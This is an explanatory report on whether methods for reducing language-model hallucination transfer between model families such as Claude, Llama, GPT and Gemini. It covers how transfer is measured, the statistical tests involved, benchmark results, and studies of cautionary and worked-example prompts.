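# Hallucination mitigation across model families: whether gains on Claude, Llama and other models transfer between providers

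## What is hallucination mitigation, and what would it mean for a gain to transfer?

Hallucination mitigation means reducing the number of false or unsupported statements that large language models produce. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to write by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. This process doesn't check sentences against facts, so a model can describe an invented court case as fluently as a real one. Researchers have proposed many remedies and often describe them as "model-agnostic", meaning they should work on any company's model. Whether they do matters to anyone who switches models or runs several together.

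### What counts as a hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as content that is fluent and grammatical but factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence. One of their examples is an error of knowledge, in which a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia instead of Riyadh. Another is an error of reasoning, in which a model answers 5+5x5 with 50, the result of adding before multiplying, instead of 30. In a third, the user supplies a sentence saying that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems, then asks what harm it does. The model answers that plastic pollution disrupts recycling in cities, which may be true but is not supported by the supplied text.

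An answer can be true even if its source text doesn't support it. Alansari and Luqman also count such answers as hallucinations. In their example, an answer correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date missing from the reference text. Jane Austen did finish a first version that year. Whether the addition is a fault depends on the task. A bank's chatbot that must answer from the bank's own policy documents should add nothing to them, while a general assistant does little harm by adding a true detail. Two studies can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same answers.

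Mitigation, in the broad sense, is any method that lowers the rate of hallucination or corrects a hallucination before the user sees it. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "mitigation" only for repairs to text that a model has already generated, and calls changes to data and training "prevention". The broad sense suits a comparison between providers better, since customers mostly care whether the final answer is right. A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer instead of guessing. An abstention is not a hallucination, but a model that abstains too often is not much use.

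### What each method needs from the model

Surveys usually sort mitigations by technique. Alansari and Luqman, for example, use four classes: prompting, document retrieval, reasoning methods, and changes to the model itself. Sorting methods by the model access they require is more useful for studying transfer, because access determines which models a method can be tried on.

Black-box methods need only the text that a model returns. They include prompting, and also retrieval, in which a search step finds relevant passages and places them before the question. Consistency checks compare several answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. In rewriting, a model receives a draft and its suspect claims and produces a corrected version.

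A white-box method needs access to more than the text a model produces. It may need the weights (the billions of numbers set during training), the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, or the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes a passage). Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on new examples. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether the answer is false. Activation steering adds chosen numbers to the activations during generation to push the output toward, for example, more cautious answers.

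| Method | What it needs | On Claude | On Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, supplied documents, consistency checks, rewriting | Returned text | Open to any customer | Open to anyone |
| Token-probability scores | Probabilities of next tokens | Unavailable through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Open to anyone running the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a provider that tunes for the customer | Only where a provider offers it | Open to anyone with the hardware |
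| Probes, activation steering | Activations | Closed to customers | Open to anyone running the weights |

A model's uncertainty is harder to measure when the model is closed. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, take the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates" and suppose that a model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is then about 0.90. If one word had a probability of 0.9, entropy would fall to around 0.4, indicating greater confidence. Anyone with the weights can compute this directly. For a closed model, Pesaranghader and Li suggest estimating the probabilities from repeated samples or scoring the text with a separate open-weight model. The second method takes little compute, but it assumes that uncertainty estimates transfer between models. They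 warn that it measures the open model's uncertainty about the text, with a bias wherever the two models differ in knowledge or style.

### Claude, Llama and the other families

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage. For example, Meta trained Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on data generated by its larger Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). A provider is the company that builds or serves a model. Anthropic does both for Claude, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers Claude alongside Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, as AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows. So a customer can change families without changing providers, or the reverse.

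Anthropic keeps Claude's weights closed. Its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, appear in its *Announcements* under November 9, 2026. Anthropic also has an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, but it ignores requests for token probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. It also returns only one answer per request, so a check that compares five answers takes five requests.

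Fine-tuning has been a narrow exception. From 2024, customers could tune one small Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists no other Claude model, but it lists seven Llama models. AWS accepts no new tuning jobs on a model once it has "legacy" status, which Claude 3 Haiku received in Amazon's main regions on March 10, 2026. All seven Llama models had the same status by the end of September. Anyone with a copy of Llama's weights can still tune the model elsewhere, which Claude's customers can't do because they never had a copy of its weights.

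Meta has stopped releasing Llama models; the last was Llama 4, in April 2025. A year later it released the first model in its new Muse family (*Introducing Muse Spark*), and Muse replaced Llama in Meta's own chatbots. Meta then set July 6, 2026 as the closing date for the Llama API, its service for offering the models to developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版*, 2026). AWS plans to remove its remaining Llama 3 and Llama 4 models from Bedrock on March 30, 2027.

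Researchers can still repeat old Llama experiments with downloaded weights. The largest Meta model available for new white-box work is Muse Spark Open, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta released its weights on October 15, 2026, under a license with limited commercial terms. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, which makes it too large for many university laboratories. Muse Glimmer runs on a single consumer graphics card and seems a likelier choice for repeating a small Llama study. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

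The other main families in late 2026 are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Mistral. The developers of the last four have released many of their models' weights. Most direct tests of transfer used models from 2024 and 2025, so a finding about "Llama" is usually about a line that Meta no longer extends and would need to be tested separately on Muse.

### How consistency checks work

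Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google proposed self-consistency voting in 2022. One model works through a problem several times, choosing tokens with some randomness so that its reasoning varies. A program then discards the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. If seven runs of 5+5x5 give 30 five times and 50 twice, the output is 30. The method suits questions with short answers that a program can count.

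SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, applies the idea to prose, where two answers rarely match word for word. It samples several more answers to the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original answer by how well the others support it. If a person's birthplace changes from sample to sample, the model probably invented it. The method can work without access to the model's weights or reference documents. It flags doubtful sentences but does not correct them.

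Semantic entropy measures the disagreement by grouping the answers by meaning and applying the entropy formula to the groups. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, four of five answers agree that a bank's profit rose and one contradicts them, which gives an entropy of about 0.50. Five answers that agree give zero, even if they all repeat the same mistake, and Pesaranghader and Li say that entropy measures fail completely on these confident errors. An obvious response is to draw the comparison answers from another model family, which may not make the same mistake.

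Such a system has up to four roles. The target is the model whose answer is being checked. Samplers produce other answers, a judge compares them with the target's, and an improver rewrites whatever fails. SelfCheckGPT uses one model as both target and sampler. FINCH-ZK, a checking system that its developers tried on Claude and Llama models, can assign the roles to models from different families.

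### Three claims in one word

A developer who calls a method model-agnostic may be claiming any of three things. Method generality means that the same method, rerun or retuned for each model, helps each of them. Direct transfer, which is more demanding, means that something tuned on one model, such as a prompt or a detector, still helps when moved unchanged to another. Cross-family help means that one family's outputs help check or correct another's. Support for one of these claims provides little evidence for the others.

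Suppose a developer has two models from different families, A and B, and 100 questions. With no special instructions, A gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and B gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The developer tries dozens of wordings on A and settles on this prompt: "Rate your confidence from 1 to 10. Below 8, reply only: I don't know." A now gets 75 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 15.

The developer then repeats the whole search on B. The best wording for B has no number, only an example of a good abstention, and it cuts wrong answers from 30 to 18. Searching for an abstention prompt has helped both models, so method generality holds. But direct transfer fails. When the developer pastes A's wording into B, B attaches a 9 to nearly every answer and still gets 29 wrong.

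Now B answers without any special prompt, and we withhold each answer that A, using its own prompt, does not match. Suppose A makes the same mistake in 6 of B's 30 errors. The comparison catches the other 24 but also withholds 8 of B's 70 correct answers. Cross-family help holds, even though the same prompt did almost nothing for B when B used it.

If B checks A instead, with the same answers, the result is poor. B shares 6 of A's 10 errors, so its answers expose only the other 4, and they also differ from 13 of A's 75 correct answers. Evidence that a model can check one from another family is therefore no evidence that the reverse works.

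### Reasons to expect transfer, and to doubt it

The model families learned from much of the same text. Meta trained the first Llama on public sources such as Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages), Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Exchange. Other developers also draw on the public web, though most disclose little about their data. Lamba and colleagues trace many hallucinations to training data, because models learn statistical associations instead of grounded facts. For example, models favor Western foods and names even when replying to Arabic prompts. Where the shared text is thin or skewed, models from different companies should fail in similar places, and a fix for one has a fair chance of working on the others.

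Models from different families also face a similar pressure to guess. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while an abstention scores zero. Developers of any model family who train toward such scores will push their models to guess, so an instruction that makes abstention acceptable would address a shared cause of hallucination.

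Both arguments favor method generality but count against cross-family help. If two families guess alike from the same text, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer, which comparing them will not catch. The differences that make a prompt borrowed from another family work poorly also make a second family useful as a check.

Models do differ in these ways. Llama 4's training data ends in August 2024, so it lacks information about later events that a newer model may have. A supplied document can fill that gap, but an instruction can't. Models may also differ in how readily they decline to answer. A warning against guessing could improve a model that rarely abstains, but make one that already abstains readily decline questions it would have answered correctly. White-box methods can be impossible to transfer directly, even between models in the same family. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B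 outputs 4,096 numbers per token and each layer of the 70B version outputs 8,192, so a probe built for one doesn't fit the other.

Transfer also depends on how models respond to instructions. Anthropic advises developers who have tweaked a prompt heavily for OpenAI's models to consider reworking it for Claude. The same request can also reach the two models in different forms. OpenAI allows system messages, which carry the developer's standing instructions, anywhere in a conversation, whereas Anthropic's compatibility interface combines them into a single message at the start. A system message placed just before the last question to remind the model to cite sources would therefore move to the top. The interface also caps temperature, the setting that controls how much sampled answers vary, at 1, and ignores most unsupported settings without raising an error. A developer who moves a consistency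 check to Claude through this interface may therefore get less varied samples without any warning.

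## How is a claim of transfer tested?

To test direct transfer, a researcher tunes an artefact (a prompt, a set of worked examples, a detector) on each model and then tests every tuned artefact on every model. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each model used in tuning and a column for each model used in testing.

### The transfer matrix and the transfer ratio

The results of the abstention prompts for the invented models A and B already fill most of a small matrix. Only A's result with B's prompt is missing, so suppose A gives 16 wrong answers with that prompt.

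| Prompt tuned on | Wrong answers from A, per 100 | Wrong answers from B, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 20 | 30 |
| A | 10 | 29 |
| B | 16 | 18 |

Method generality shows on the diagonal, where each model uses its own prompt: A improves by 10 and B by 12. Direct transfer shows in the other two cells. The transfer ratio puts the two kinds of cell together:

transfer ratio from A to B = (gain on B from the artefact tuned on A) ÷ (gain on B from the artefact tuned on B)

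In this example, the ratio from A to B is 1 ÷ 12, or about 0.08. From B to A it is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4, so transfer can be much better in one direction than the other. A ratio of 1 means the borrowed artefact works as well as one developed on B, and a negative ratio means it does harm. A ratio above 1 usually means the search on B was poor. A developer who tries sixty wordings on A and five on B will get an inflated ratio, because the weaker search lowers B's own gain, which is the denominator. The ratio is also unstable when B's own gain is close to zero, so reports should include the raw error rates with it.

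An extra row for a plain, untuned instruction, such as "Say so if you don't know", makes a good control. If that instruction helps B as much as A's tuned prompt does, the tuning added nothing that carried over.

Testing whether models from one family can help those from another requires a separate matrix, with the checking models as rows and the models whose answers they check as columns.

### Absolute and relative gains

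Whether a method appears to work equally well on two models can depend on how the gain is measured. Suppose a method cuts model A's error rate from 40% to 30% and model B's from 20% to 15%. The rate falls by 10 percentage points on A and 5 on B, so the method seems to work twice as well on A. In relative terms, it works equally well on both, because each model loses a quarter of its errors. Another common measure is the odds of an error (wrong answers divided by right ones), which fall by 36% on A and 29% on B, so by this measure the method works slightly better on A.

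Absolute gains suit a customer who wants to know how many fewer errors will reach users. Relative gains are better for comparing how well a method works on a strong model and a weak one, since a model with a 5% error rate can't improve by 10 points. But relative gains are unreliable when errors are rare, because a fall from 2 errors to 1 is a 50% gain that could easily be luck. Readers can calculate either measure if a study reports the error rates before and after for every model.

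This choice does not affect the transfer ratio, because both of its gains are measured on model B and start from the same error rate. Dividing both gains by that rate leaves the ratio unchanged.

### Counting abstentions

A model can also make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. For example, a model might get 60 questions right and 40 wrong, then with a new prompt get 55 right and 15 wrong and decline 30. Its error rate falls from 40% to 15% if all questions are counted, but only to about 21% if declined questions are excluded.

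| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 60% | 55% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong, out of the answers given | 40% | 21% |
| Wrong, out of the questions not answered correctly | 100% | 33% |

All three error measures fall by about half to two-thirds, and the number of correct answers also falls. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) uses the share of all outputs, defining hallucination risk as the probability that a model hallucinates on a random input. That probability depends on the inputs as well as the model, so a rate measured on one set of questions is of little use for predicting the rate on another. Gumaan recommends comparing a model with and without the mitigation, which at least holds the questions fixed.

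The new prompt removes 25 wrong answers and 5 right ones, so it is an improvement if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. The prompt is also selective. If the model had declined 30 questions at random, it would have removed about 12 wrong answers and 18 right ones. This comparison is important in a transfer test because a borrowed prompt may make B decline more often without making it better at picking out its doubtful answers. A study that counted only errors would still report a success, because hallucination would fall.

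### What AA-Omniscience measures

The best-known current comparison of model families on this point is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without documents or tools. They are instructed to answer only if confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model sorts each answer into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

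With c, p, i and a for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers, the benchmark has these main measures:

- accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- index, or net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate, shown in the last row of the table above, is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not answer correctly, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the model's answers are false.

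The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. On the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Gemini models have the lowest rates, followed by Command A+ at 14%. The GPT figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Claude figure is derived from its leaderboard accuracy of 68% and net score of 46, which together imply that 22% of its answers were wrong.

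| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate, v1.1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | about 70% |

These gaps look enormous partly because of the denominator. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores work out at about 59 right and 5 wrong, with the rest declined or partly right. A customer who switched from Carbon to Fable would get about 9 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. Carbon has the higher net score, 54 against 46, because the index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Fable might still be the better choice for someone who can easily check each answer.

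A low hallucination rate alone does not show that a model is knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the older version, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models they first tested.

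A successor model can improve on both accuracy and hallucination rate, or on only one. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the v1 questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the index did not change. Wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24% of all questions, so users would see fewer than two extra wrong answers per 100 questions despite the nine-point rise in the hallucination rate. OpenAI's models improved on both measures between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with the hallucination rate falling from 92% to 51% and accuracy rising by 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

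These figures compare models, and none tests a mitigation. The hallucination rate would also be a poor measure of some mitigations. If a supplied document turned 20 of a model's 40 wrong answers into right ones and the model never abstained, its errors would halve but its hallucination rate would stay at 100%. The rate suits methods that teach a model when to decline, but the share of all questions answered wrongly is a better measure for methods that add knowledge.

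### Testing the gain on one model

A fall in errors can be luck, particularly with a few hundred questions. Since the same model answers the same questions before and after, the right test is a paired one, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every question whose result stayed the same. Of the rest, let b be the number that went from wrong to right and c the number that went from right to wrong. If the method does nothing, each change is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

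χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 changes, a researcher should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

Suppose a method cuts a model's errors on 200 questions from 80 to 60. If it fixed 30 answers and broke 10, χ² is (30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10, and the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance (the p-value) is about 0.002. If it fixed 70 and broke 50, the net gain is still 20 questions, but the method changed 120 answers instead of 40, so χ² is only 3.3 and the p-value is 0.07. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only that the error rate fell from 40% to 30%.

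McNemar's test handles only two outcomes, and abstention adds a third. The simplest solution is to run the test twice, once on "wrong or not wrong" and once on "right or not right". In the example with 30 abstentions, suppose the model declined 25 questions it had got wrong and 5 it had got right, and changed nothing else. The fall in wrong answers is then far beyond chance. The loss of right answers has a p-value of 0.06, so 100 questions are too few to tell whether the prompt reduces right answers.

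### Testing the difference between two gains

A significant gain on model A and a non-significant gain on model B don't show that a method fails to transfer. Papers on several models often report such results, and readers draw that conclusion, but Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned against this kind of inference in 2006. Suppose the test again has 200 questions. On A, the method fixes 30 answers and breaks 12, a gain of 9 points with a p-value of about 0.006. On B, it fixes 22 and breaks 12, a gain of 5 points with a p-value of 0.09. Only the gain on A is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the two gains differ by only 4 points.

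The test needs to estimate the difference between the gains on A and B. Each question scores +1 on a model if the method fixed the answer, −1 if it broke it and 0 if nothing changed. Subtracting B's score from A's for each question and averaging the results gives the difference between the gains, here 0.04, or 4 points. To find its uncertainty, a program can draw 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats, recalculate the average, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. If the changes on the two models are unrelated, the interval runs from about −4 to +12 points, so the method could be rather better on A or slightly better on B. The interval is narrower when the method tends to fix or break the same questions on both models, which is a reason to test both on the same questions.

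Detecting a difference between gains takes far more data than detecting the gains themselves. With numbers like these, about 200 questions give an 80% chance of detecting A's gain of 9 points, but detecting a true difference of 4 points between gains takes about 1,800. FINCH-ZK's results on Claude and Llama need the same test.

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that the method works equally well. To support that claim, the researcher has to state in advance whether gains will be absolute or relative and how large a difference would matter, perhaps 3 points. The whole interval then has to lie inside that margin. The interval above extends well outside it.

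### Tuning and testing on the same questions

A search over prompts finds lucky wordings as well as good ones. For example, a developer might test 40 wordings whose true gain is zero. Each wording changes 20 of a model's 100 answers, and each change is equally likely to be from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The best of the 40 will still appear to gain nearly 10 points on average, because the developer picked it after seeing the scores.

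The luck inflates scores on the diagonal of the matrix, where each prompt is tested on the model and questions used to select it, and mostly disappears when the prompt moves to another model. Transfer then seems to fail when there may have been no real gain to carry over. Tuning on one set of questions and filling every cell of the matrix from another corrects this. Repeating the whole search a few times also helps, since one search on model A may by chance find a wording that suits model B and the next may not.

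Public questions raise a similar problem, because developers can tune on them and they can end up in training data. When Artificial Analysis (2026) built v1.1, it removed the old public questions and released a new public subset, calibrated to match the private questions. At launch, the average difference in net score between the two sets was 0.2 points across 86 models. If a model later scored higher on the public set than on the private one, that would be reason to suspect it had been tuned or trained on the public questions.

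### Which model gave the answer?

A study that records only "Claude" or "Llama" can't be repeated, and even a full model name may not identify the model that answered. When Anthropic's safety systems flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic may send it to an older model instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Fable 5, and it included those answers in the score. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores on its own benchmarks, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. If a mitigation prompt changed which requests were flagged, it would also change which model answered them, and a researcher could mistake the effect of that switch for a gain from the prompt.

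Testers also need to record the benchmark version. Models score on average 2 points lower on v1.1 than on v1, but adding 2 points doesn't reliably correct for this, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on v1 and 46 on v1.1. The grader can matter as well. Jackson and colleagues used a Gemini model, which would be a concern if judges favor models from their own family.

Most transfer studies also test only a handful of models, and adding questions doesn't make up for that. If a study compares one Claude model with one Llama model, the two differ in size, age and training as well as family, so readers can't tell which of these explains a difference in their gains. Differences within a family can be larger than those between families. On v1, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 72.6% ten months later. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that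 Claude models led the launch ranking for low hallucination, while Jackson and colleagues listed Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models with high rates. A year later, Gemini models held the two lowest places.

If a method reduces errors on all three models in a study, the agreement could be due to chance, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. Six models would all have to agree to bring that chance below 5%, and even this assumes that the models are independent. Two Claude models and two Llama models are not really four separate trials, but testing at least two from each family shows whether a difference follows the family or just the model.

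## Do instructions that reduce hallucination in one model work in another?

The clearest test of one cautionary prompt on several models comes from medicine. For *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases, which physicians checked. Each case contained one invented detail: a laboratory test, a finding from an examination or scan, or a disease. The researchers counted a model's answer as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what the nonexistent test had shown.

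Each of six models gave 300 answers under default settings, 300 with a prompt meant to reduce hallucination, and 300 at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. That made 5,400 answers in total. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the prompt was a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate.

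| | Default | With caution | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six models | 66% | 44% | 22 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 30 | 57% |
| Mean of the other five | about 69% | about 48% | about 20 | about 30% |

In their abstract, Omar and colleagues report before-and-after rates only for GPT-4o (53% and 23%) and for the mean of all six models (66% and 44%). Each model answered the same number of cases, so the mean for the other five was about 69% before, (6 × 66 − 53) ÷ 5, and about 48% after, (6 × 44 − 23) ÷ 5.

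GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate of the six models and still improved more than the others did on average, by either measure. A developer who had tested the caution only on GPT-4o would have expected the other models to gain almost twice as much, in relative terms, as they did. Eyal Klang, a senior author, said in the press release that the caution cut errors "nearly in half", but the mean reduction was smaller than that and GPT-4o's was larger.

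The mean for the other five models could also hide a failure in one of them. It would fall by 20 points if the caution cut the rate by 25 points in four models and did nothing in the fifth. The models' starting rates differed widely. Medical Economics (2025) reported that the worst model, a distilled version of DeepSeek, hallucinated in more than 80% of cases.

A bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of data on false alarms. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that rejected every detail as doubtful would have scored perfectly. Most details in real patient notes are genuine, and a prompt that leads a model to question an invented test might also lead it to question a rare but real one. As with abstention, a fall in errors doesn't show how many good answers were lost because of the prompt. Measuring that would require matching cases with a real detail in place of the invented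 one.

Setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement. If a model's most probable response is to accept the invented term, removing randomness makes it accept the term more consistently.

### GPT-5 was worse without the caution and better with it

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated their test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*. The model adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single mitigation prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a relative reduction of 88%, compared with 57% for GPT-4o.

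A hospital comparing the two models would therefore choose GPT-4o under default settings but GPT-5 with the caution in place. The second study may have worded its prompt differently, which would account for some of the gap. Another plausible explanation is that newer models follow instructions more closely, including the implied instruction to take a patient's record at face value, so they also respond more strongly when someone withdraws that instruction.

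Even within one family, this comparison shows that a model's default hallucination rate is a poor predictor of how it will respond to a prompt. A developer who upgrades to the same company's next model needs to repeat the test, and may find that an old prompt has become more useful.

Both studies used models that were more than a year old by December 2026. Mount Sinai announced another study of safety prompts in October 2026, but its main result concerns safer clinical choices rather than whether models repeat an invented detail. No comparable results exist for the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models on the invented-detail cases.

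### Adding worked examples

Developers also put worked examples in prompts, usually a few questions with good answers. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using a benchmark of 9,448 items that separates four sources of error: wrong knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. Its hallucination rate is 100 minus the score, so it includes failed mathematics problems and answers of the wrong length, which many researchers would not call hallucinations.

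Changing the number of examples had very little effect on Llama 3.1 8B's error rates. Going from no examples to three cut the error rate from 43.9% to 43.0% for wrong knowledge, from 13.3% to 11.8% for missing knowledge and from 35.5% to 35.0% for instructions. Examples can show a model the expected format, but three can't supply the thousands of facts it lacks. By comparison, fine-tuning the same model on mathematical reasoning cut its mathematics errors by 6 points and raised its wrong-knowledge errors by 24.

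One small Llama model is a poor guide to other models, and a study of chess puzzles suggests that the effect of adding examples to a prompt varies a great deal. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 559 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move in the reference solution. One of their methods kept the instruction unchanged and added only examples from puzzles that the model itself had solved. Accuracy rose in four models and fell in four, though some of the changes were tiny. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from 26.3% to 32.4%, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 31.7% to 23.2%. Since each model had its own examples, even the method did not generalize across models.

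The PRISM scores suggest that a prompt might help some models more than others partly because models make different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had nearly the same error rate for missing knowledge, 6.4% and 6.2%. Claude did much better on reasoning (19.7% against Llama's 29.5%), and Llama did slightly better on following instructions (13.1% against Claude's 15.8%). A prompt that helps only with reasoning therefore has more errors to correct in Llama.

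### One detailed prompt on models from four providers

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested a longer hand-written prompt on six newer models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok. They asked each model four questions about quitting smoking, each time introducing the user as one of twelve people, such as a 16-year-old student or a 40-year-old lung specialist. A program checked the 2,880 answers for seven kinds of fact, including nicotine replacement, prescription medicines and withdrawal symptoms.

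Their prompt required the models to give every user a minimum of medical content. The models had to name particular medicines, mention health risks and behavioral support, and not leave out drug names or shorten an answer because the user seemed young. The prompt listed the drug names, so it worked partly like a supplied document. The fact counts below exclude a question about quitting while pregnant, for which the prompt made an exception.

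| Model | Facts out of 7, before | After | Words, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.10 | 4.66 | 194 | 248 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.71 | 5.08 | 199 | 350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.01 | 5.14 | 1,117 | 456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.41 | 5.77 | 1,123 | 597 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.86 | 6.05 | 453 | 347 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.14 | 5.53 | 622 | 296 |

The behavior that the prompt asked for most directly appeared in every model. Without the prompt, all six models named prescription medicines to teenagers much less often than to adults. The prompt narrowed that gap by 25 to 62 percentage points. The prompt's side effects varied much more between models. Answers from both Claude models got longer, while answers from the other four got shorter, by more than half for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

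Grok was the only model whose fact count fell, from 6.14 to 5.53. Most of that fall is harmless, because 0.52 of it comes from mentions of quitting "cold turkey" dropping from 56% of answers to 4%. The prompt excluded methods without good evidence, but the program still counted cold turkey as one of the seven facts. The fall in mentions of health risks, from 83% to 63%, is more worrying because the prompt included an instruction to mention them. Yousefi and colleagues think that the prompt made Grok compress its answers too far. Grok's answers were the most complete to begin with, so they had the least room to improve and the most facts to lose.

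The prompt's effect varied as much within model families as between them. Claude Sonnet gained 1.38 facts and Claude Haiku 0.56, while Gemini Pro gained 1.37 and Gemini Flash only 0.14, which could be due to chance. Someone who tested the prompt on one Gemini model and expected the same gain on the other would have been wrong.

On the pregnancy question, the models were told not to recommend the medicines to pregnant users. Grok's rate of naming them fell from 90% to 12%, while the other five models usually still named them but warned against them. Yousefi and colleagues spot-checked the answers by hand and found none that recommended the medicines, so both kinds of response followed the instruction. Automatic scoring that only searched for drug names would have shown the prompt working on Grok and failing on the other models.

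These results don't measure hallucination, since leaving out a fact is different from stating a false one. But many anti-hallucination prompts are also lists of requirements, such as citing a source for each claim, and could have similar side effects. A prompt that transfers well can also spread a mistake to the customers of several providers at once. Official guidance does not recommend these medicines for minors, but the study's prompt made no exception for them, and it raised the rate at which all six models, from four providers, named these medicines to teenagers.

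### Prompts tuned on one model and moved to another

In the work discussed so far, people wrote the instructions. Prompt optimizers automate this. A program tries a prompt on training questions, often has a second model analyze the failures and propose a revision, and keeps whichever version scores best. After many rounds, the prompt suits the model it was tried on. Researchers have tested how such prompts transfer across many pairs of models, but on tasks other than hallucination.

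In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts tuned for one model work on others, using eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. They left out Claude because their wider study needed token probabilities. They used ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions in which a model reads a passage and decides whether it supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They tuned a prompt for each model with an optimizer called GEPA, then ran every prompt on every model with 400 questions.

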